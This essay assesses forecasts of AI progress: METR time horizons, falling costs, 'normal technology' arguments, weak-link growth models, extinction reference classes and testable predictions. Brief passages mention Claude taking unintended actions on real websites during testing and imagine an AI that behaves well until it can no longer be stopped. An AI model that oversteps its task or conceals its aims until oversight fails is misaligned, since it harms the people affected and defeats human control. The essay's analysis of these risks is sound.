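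Solar is a famous success, so judging extrapolation by this case alone would be a mistake. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested the method on 53 technologies and found that past rates of improvement were a useful guide, with errors that grew in a fairly predictable way the further ahead they forecast. Even solar panels stopped getting cheaper for several years in the mid-2000s, when refined silicon ran short.

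### Carbon dioxide and warming

In 1958 the chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The air then held about 315 parts per million, and it now holds more than 425. Nobody had ever watched an industrial civilization do this to its atmosphere, so forecasters had to rely on physics. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the infrared radiation that carries heat back out to space. The extra heat it traps, in watts per square meter, is roughly

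5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration),

or about 1.6 for the rise since 1958. The earth then warms until it sheds as much heat as it receives. How much warming that takes is harder to calculate, because it depends on clouds and water vapor.

Extra carbon dioxide should warm the ground but cool the upper atmosphere, whereas a brighter sun, a rival explanation for the warming, should warm both. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the cooling in 1967, and satellites have since measured it.

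*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures. A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modelers assumed. When the paper corrected for the difference in emissions, 14 of the 17 were consistent with what happened.

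James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected warming about 50% faster than what occurred, largely because he overestimated future emissions of methane and of the ozone-destroying gases that governments were starting to phase out. His model projected warming well once its inputs were corrected to match actual emissions.

The early projections were harder to get right than they may seem. Global temperatures had been flat or slightly falling from the 1940s to the early 1970s, so extrapolating them would have missed the warming. The modelers predicted it because they followed the trend in its cause and had a theory connecting the two.

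### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. (The model itself usually finishes several times faster.) METR fits a curve that amounts to

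chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take h as 12 hours and β as 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026. The model then succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and about 82% of one-hour tasks. So a model with a 12-hour horizon can still fail nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

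The newest figures come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, who added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the length of task that models could finish doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, the best model would have been somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026.

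The margins of error are wide. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set took a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) measured the human time for only five of those and had to estimate the rest. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

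Small choices therefore change the result a good deal. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. The human times are also noisy, and those for about one attempt in five are off by more than a factor of three.

This is a serious problem when comparing two models released a month apart. It matters much less for the long trend, because on a curve that doubles every 3.6 months, a factor-of-two error shifts the date by only 3.6 months.

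The choice of scale is harder to dismiss. A straight line on a graph of doublings suggests that each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons came easily, but this can't explain the recent growth, which came at task lengths where difficulty does rise steadily.

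### Cost and efficiency

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 13-fold in a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this at four times the pace at which DNA sequencing got cheaper and 18 times the pace for lithium batteries.

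The most quoted example is a steeper decline than the average. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for an AI model to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives as a roughly 725-fold decline. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

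Estimates also vary with the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 3-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another. Another estimate, based on the prices companies charge for the same performance, ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The "about 13-fold" figure is an average over five tests, so the figure for a particular kind of work could be very different. Developers can also train a small model on the kinds of questions in a well-known test, which lowers the cost of a given score more than the cost of other work.

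Algorithmic efficiency, a related measure, is the reduction, due to better methods, in the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. Measuring it over many years is awkward because models become too good for each test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gets around this by linking tests together. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. If a third model took both, its two scores show how much harder the second test is, and researchers can place all three models on one scale.

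Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier study led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the computing needed halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement a year. Its 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The newer estimate is above that range, so the pace is uncertain by at least a factor of two. The sixfold estimate also can't be multiplied by the 13-fold fall in cost, because some of the same improvements make models cheaper both to train and to run.

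### Trends that bend or jump

A long trend can stop. Airliners flew at about 100 miles an hour in the 1920s and nearly 600 by 1960, and today's fly no faster. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and airlines didn't want to pay for the extra fuel. An engineer who knew this could have predicted that speeds would level off, but not from the speed records alone.

AI progress comes mainly from better methods and more computing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing the key to progress. Companies have sustained that growth partly by spending several times as much as they did a few years ago, but they can't keep multiplying budgets that are already in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The curves have recently steepened, but they should flatten if better methods don't make up for slower growth in computing.

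Trends can also jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) summarizes a study by AI Impacts of nearly forty measures of technological progress, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record bridge length had been growing by half a meter a year and a new bridge beat it by 50 meters, the jump was worth 100 years. It found ten jumps clearly worth more than 100 years, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

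These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts mostly looked where somebody already suspected one. Jumps do happen, though, often when a new method replaces an old one, as when the telegraph replaced ships for carrying messages. The clearest case is the atomic bomb, which raised explosive energy per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress but produced no clear jump in energy per dollar.

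The survey found no large jump in the playing strength of chess programs, or in image recognition in 2012, when a program called AlexNet set off the present boom in AI. These smooth AI trends don't rule out a sudden leap, but anyone who predicts one needs to support the prediction with a causal explanation as well as trend data.

### The case against the AI curves

Every task in METR's original set has an answer that a computer can score. Most jobs can't be scored this way, so progress on METR's tasks, as on mathematical proofs, may be faster than progress on other work.

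*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the best case for this view, using data from OpenAI and Google on how models perform on work inside those companies. Naam asks how long a task can be before models fail more than 20% of the time. According to Faisal, the answer is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, implies figures more than 100 times too high. The gap has roughly tripled since June.

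Other results are consistent with this. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

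Part of Naam's gap, however, comes from the units. METR times people who are new to the project and says they probably take longer than a professional who does similar work every day. A repair that takes a newcomer four hours may take the engineer who wrote the code thirty minutes. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's work. Naam's data are a good argument against ignoring that warning, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

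The 80% standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. Suppose that 15% of the jobs employees give a model are impossible or too vague for anyone to finish. A model that did 90% of the others would succeed 76.5% of the time and miss the standard, even if every job took five minutes. At a lower standard, models can handle much longer tasks. By Udinmwen's account, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, which is far longer than 16 minutes but still far short of a working week.

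If real work lagged behind METR's tasks by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. So whether the gap is widening, as Naam claims, matters more than its size. If it keeps widening, the METR curve will be a poor guide to when AI can do ordinary research work. But OpenAI's figures cover only June to October, and the estimates they are compared with are extrapolations. METR's own judgment tasks suggest some progress. A year ago the models' designs for new tests were "clearly below the bar," and the newest ones are "borderline above" it.

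Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of office work. The evidence that AI is improving slowly at real work is much weaker, and a year of data from several companies would do much to settle the question.

### From a rising score to an outcome

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not show what effects those abilities will have. The claim that AI will soon speed up its own development is a good example, because several groups have tried to measure that effect directly.

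METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by two researchers in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear numerical score.

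Speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose coding takes 60 of every 100 hours of research, and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes six hours and the other work still takes 40, so the whole job takes 46 hours and goes about 2.2 times as fast. OpenAI's staff write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company similarly doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with those increases (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

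METR has also tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

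If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up AI research, but that doesn't mean runaway growth will follow. Theory gave a threshold for the neutron count in a chain reaction, but no theory says that runaway growth should begin at a time horizon of one week or a doubling of the pace of research. A twofold speed-up could be an early stage of runaway growth or a gain that disappears as research gets harder. Repeating METR's assessment every few months would help to tell which, since the speed-up should keep increasing in the first case and level off or fall in the second.

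## Whether a new technology brings new outcomes

A technology can improve at a record pace and still have ordinary consequences. People who call AI unprecedented often make two claims at once. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, does so in *Import AI 458*. He writes that an AI able to build its own successor would belong to a class of technology that "has never existed before," and that it would utterly transform the economy. He could be right about the technology and wrong about the economy. History has examples of every combination:

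| | Familiar outcome | New outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar technology | Another motorway that goes over budget | The shipping container |
| New technology | Electricity and computers, judged by American growth | The smallpox vaccine |

The shipping container was only a steel box, but once shippers agreed on standard sizes in the 1960s, cranes could load a ship in hours instead of days, and it became cheap to make goods on one continent for shops on another. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, and by 1980 it had made smallpox the first human disease to be wiped out.

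The most surprising cases are electricity and computers, which did not change the long-run growth rate of the American economy. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarizes an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that this rate held through the arrival of electric power, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Someone in 1970 might reasonably have predicted an unrecognizable economy if they had known that a desktop computer would now have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

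The steady growth rate is less reassuring than it looks. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years makes people about twenty times richer, so the way people lived changed greatly even though the rate didn't. Jones (2026) also allows, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth might have slowed without the great inventions. A record that starts in 1870 leaves out the Industrial Revolution, which had already raised growth from almost nothing. Robin Hanson's longer list of growth transitions includes it, which is one reason he expected another jump.

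Some inventions raise growth for longer than others. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb let people work after dark, but the gain stopped growing once everybody had one. The dynamo led to further inventions for decades, and the microscope made research itself more productive. AI could have all three effects, which makes lasting growth effects more plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how large they will be.

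### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting AI to follow a familiar pattern. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important.

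In a talk of the same name, Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals learn to use the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt. The last two stages are diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy.

Something different limits how fast each stage can go. A model that is usually right may still be too unreliable to sell, users need time to learn, and a company may have to reorganize before it gains much. Factories had this last problem with electricity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and saved little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged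 the factory to suit the work.

The stages also need different measurements. Benchmarks such as METR's time horizons measure the first stage, and economic statistics measure the last. A 2024 survey that Narayanan cites found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

In September 2025 the two men clarified their position in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if it improves rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people may take years to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users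 used them on a given day.

That example also shows how quickly a developer can remove a barrier. Users had to choose the reasoning models themselves until OpenAI added a switch that chose automatically, and use then rose dramatically without anyone having to learn anything. The same might happen on a larger scale if AI can do whole jobs. Manufacturers had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but most companies already know how to give work to a remote employee.

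Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on AI that improves itself. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that even this would not be an exception to the usual patterns. In a footnote to the 2025 clarification, he and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it. This change makes the thesis narrower and better, because they now name a development that could overturn it.

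*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow institutions are evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that if failed predictions of a sharp break were enough to refute new ones, nothing could ever change more than it had before. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a sharp break is coming.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who work with AI, rather than with people alone, and the essay disputes this too. The chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and for years such teams beat computers playing alone. From about 2013, the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where fast calculation matters, but think most work is different. The essay responds with the example of predicting a protein's shape, where earlier methods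 had stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This example shows that speed is not the only human limitation, but it doesn't establish how many jobs are like predicting protein shapes.

Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way. He may well be right, but the way people adopt a technology doesn't determine its eventual effects. People also adopted the telephone one household at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong argument about speed and a weaker one about what the economy will look like once adaptation is complete. They say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

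### Weak links

Jones takes the prospect of full automation more seriously than most economists do. In the abstract of his essay, he calls AI in some sense just the latest general-purpose technology, but says a case can be made that this time is different because automating intelligence itself may have broader effects than electricity did. Electricity could turn a drill, but somebody still had to decide where to drill. People would have no such task left if AI could do all mental work, and AI with robots all physical work, more cheaply than they can.

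He still expects large gains to take decades, because of what he calls weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* had excellent engines, but it broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. Production is often limited by its weakest part in the same way.

Suppose each patient at a clinic needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing. The staff can do either job and work a total of 16 hours a day, so they treat eight patients. If software then does the diagnosis instantly and for free, the staff can spend all 16 hours nursing and treat 16 patients. Making the software a thousand times better would not let them treat any more. If robots take over 59 of the 60 minutes of nursing, the clinic can treat 960 patients, each of whom still needs a minute of staff time. Once robots take over that last minute, staff time no longer limits the number of patients, which then depends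 on how many machines the clinic has. If machines can build more machines, the number of patients can grow as fast as the number of machines.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, do this for a whole economy. If machines perform some tasks in unlimited quantity, then

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks account for now, and σ measures how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. At zero it doesn't help at all, and as σ approaches one the gain becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The formula gives:

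| Tasks automated without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| All mental work (about a third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| Everything | no limit | no limit |

Unlimited free software would therefore make Americans only 1–2% richer. But the calculation holds everything else fixed, including the work of the people machines replace. In the clinic, the staff would go home during the hours they used to spend on diagnosis, and the clinic would still treat eight patients. Many of them would actually move to other tasks, so in this respect the calculation underestimates the gains from partial automation.

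Jones and Tonetti find that automating new tasks has raised productivity more than improving the machines already in use. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their existing machines, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation.

They simulate the future in two ways. If machines improve at the pace they have kept up across American business, growth creeps up to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how slowly people improve at those tasks. (An infinite income means that the model has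 stopped describing a world with a limited supply of land and materials.)

The inputs are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic," and used introspection to choose the rate at which people improve. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the approach but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will, in that view, come sooner than Jones allows.

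Radiology is a small test of the idea. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains that they do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. Narayanan is less sure of this explanation. He notes that nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI, so perhaps a job is more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, even an accurate count of the tasks AI can do will be a poor guide to employment.

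### What the economy shows in late 2026

The government's revised estimate, reported by Axios in November, showed the American economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI building boom. Such investment counts as output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful, so the growth rate is little evidence of what AI does for the businesses that use it.

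Output per hour of work is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a 2.1% rise from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025) puts average growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% from then until 2025. So productivity is growing a little faster than its average since 2007, but no faster than its average in the six decades before that. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, and nothing like that has appeared in the productivity figures.

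Official statistics may miss some of the gains. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites research by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts understate AI's contribution when it saves time or improves quality without raising revenue. If a lawyer uses AI to write a better contract for the same fee, measured output stays the same. But it would be hard for such gaps in measurement to hide growth of 20% a year.

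Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads did not rise to match. A weak link elsewhere in the release process would produce this gap between coding and releases. If coding took 36 of every 100 hours that go into a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would let a team produce 30% more releases. The 36% is only a guess that fits the results, and the study's measure of activity may not correspond to speed. Downloads lagged for a different reason, which is that people have only so much use for new software.

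In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80% of each group expected 2030 to resemble 2026. These are opinions, not observations, and a sizable minority expected something else.

These figures contradict any prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by now, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether it later explodes, collapses or keeps rising gradually. Ordinary growth in 2026 is about equally likely in all three cases, so observing it does little to show which one will happen.

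### Why technologists and economists stay apart

Most economists expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth, while people in the AI industry expect much more, sometimes as much as 30. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), by a skeptic of explosive growth, asks why years of argument have not narrowed the gap.

The essay discusses a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. The two groups read each other's reasons and could win rewards for predicting each other's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to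 80 hours learning to state the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their views did not converge either.

According to the essay, people are right not to change their forecasts much, because the arguments are weak. Their forecasts come mostly from prior beliefs shaped by a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Economic models don't help enough, because a model such as Jones and Tonetti's produces explosive growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others, so readers can keep whichever assumptions they find natural.

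Fairly modest evidence would close the gap. By Bayes' rule, going from 2.5% to 25% requires a likelihood ratio of 13. Two independent findings would be enough if each were 3.6 times more probable in a world headed for explosive growth than in one that isn't. If dozens of hours of discussion produced nothing that strong, the essay's diagnosis is plausible, though stubbornness could also explain the failure to converge. The essay also admits that calling an argument weak because it persuades nobody is close to a tautology.

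Other writers trace the disagreement to testable beliefs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of it to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that forecasts of extra annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and attributes the spread to three assumptions, each of which already yields testable predictions. Looking for testable beliefs is more useful than appealing to starting beliefs, because two people with different life experiences can still agree on what to measure. Coding activity and software releases are good things to measure first.

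The two camps also overlap. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (AI & Tech Brief, *AI's economic reckoning*). The signatories committed to very little by writing "may" and "could," but many economists evidently don't think growth is fixed at 2%.

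*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates beliefs about where AI is heading from beliefs about how fast and how far it will go. Jones agrees with the technologists about much of the direction and disagrees mainly about speed. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Why extinction needs a separate argument

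Even if AI is wholly new and the economy grows by 30% a year, it doesn't follow that AI will kill everybody. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill people everywhere, including on remote islands, and why nobody would stop it in time.

AI could cause a catastrophe even if economic growth stays ordinary, because a catastrophe may not require many people to use it. AI needs millions of users to raise national income, but one person could use it to design a virus. Jones warns that weak links may bring the risks sooner even as they delay the benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Some of Claude's unintended actions on real websites took place during Anthropic's own tests, although Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it.

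Most technologies, such as plows and telephones, could not have ended humanity, so their record is irrelevant when skeptics point out, as they often do, that no technology has done so. Only nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered germs come close to having that power, and people have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years.

The record also can't include an extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the same gap in the collider's safety case. If a technology had a 10% chance per decade of killing everyone, humanity would still have about a 43% chance of lasting eight decades, and the survivors would see no extinction in their record.

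Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to a whole species. Even if it applies fully, eighty years of survival is only 2.3 times more probable with a safe technology than with one that carries a 10% risk per decade.

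Smaller disasters leave survivors who can record them, and no recorded industrial accident has come near to killing 1% of humanity. This is evidence against dangers that come in all sizes, because such dangers should cause many small disasters before a total one. It is much weaker evidence against a danger that would give little warning, such as an AI that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

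People who fear AI prefer a different reference class, cases in which a more capable species displaced another. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, and the moa, giant flightless birds that had lived there for millions of years, died out within about two centuries. Neanderthals died out some 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe, although researchers still dispute the cause. In a related comparison, Jones asks how we would react to a spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth.

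This class has the same problem as financial crises, in that people remember the encounters that led to extinction and forget the ones that didn't. Rats and ants, for example, have done well alongside humans. It is also easy to decide afterward that whichever species won was the more capable one. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds because it could climb to their nests at night and they had no defense, but hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than the birds.

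The comparison also leaves out that people build AI, choose which systems to keep, and run the power stations it depends on. The moa had no such control over the settlers. A trained system also won't necessarily seek food, land or offspring. But the comparison may understate the danger, since a program can copy itself in minutes, while a species needs years to raise a new generation.

So neither class gives a usable base rate for extinction by AI, and the risk depends on whether the cause of the earlier displacements is present. Humans mostly destroyed other species by hunting them or taking their land, and seldom because they wanted them extinct. For AI to do the same to us, it would have to pursue something that conflicted with our survival and be able to get it despite our resistance. So far, AI meets these conditions only in part.

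Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, the most speculative risk they consider. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and they compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI is more like nuclear war, whose probability no measurement can settle. Each comparison fits part of the problem, because researchers can learn how trained systems behave but cannot measure in advance how companies and governments will respond.

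The research may also take too long. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, values scientists' strict standards of evidence because those standards allow people with very different starting beliefs to agree. But she notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and that scientists took about eighty more years to reach anything like a consensus. If AI is dangerous, governments will probably have to act on evidence that scientists still consider preliminary.

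## Near-term predictions that could fail

Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out whether AI causes a catastrophe, so people on both sides look for predictions that can be tested within a few years. Many of these predictions provide almost no evidence even when correct, because they would have come true whichever side was right.

### What makes a prediction risky

In 1919 Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now count this case as part of that experience too.

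In May 1919, astronomers photographed stars close to the sun during an eclipse. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun would bend their light by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice as much as Newton's theory implied. The measurements could have contradicted Einstein, but they were close to his figure. Popper concluded that a prediction supports a theory only if it is risky, meaning that it would probably fail if the theory were false. Alfred Adler's explanations of children's behavior didn't support his psychological theory in this way, because he could have explained any child's behavior with it.

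Paul Meehl used weather forecasts to show that some predictions run a greater risk of failing than others. If a theory of climate predicts rain sometime next April, and it rains, nobody is impressed. If the theory correctly predicts that it will rain on exactly seven days, people may call it luck. But if it correctly predicts which seven days, they should take it seriously, because there are about two million ways to pick seven days out of thirty.

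One failed prediction doesn't necessarily refute a theory. Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists usually blame something other than the theory first, and sometimes they are right. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but astronomers searched for decades and never found it.

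Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to explain why a known planet's orbit didn't match predictions. By Lakatos's standard, this kind of excuse is respectable if it leads to new predictions that come true, as the one about Neptune did. An explanation that only accommodates the failure counts for little, because a clever person can invent one for any result. Meehl added that we should be more patient with a theory if many of its risky predictions have already come true.

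A fair test requires the two sides to state a prediction in advance, give it a date, agree on how to measure the result, and put different odds on it. If one side gives an event an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, the result will favor one of them by four to one. If both give it 80%, the result can't help decide between them, however dramatic it is.

It can be hard to tell whether a prediction has failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecast seemed to have clearly failed, but the result was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

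People should also state their objections to a test in advance. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the median superforecaster expects AI to beat their score by 2028. But Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them also said this would show little, partly because the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024 and partly because, with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass by luck. These objections would have sounded like excuses after a defeat, but because they were raised beforehand, the test's designers can still address them.

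### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well also agree about the long-term risks. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

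AI did better than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
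| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

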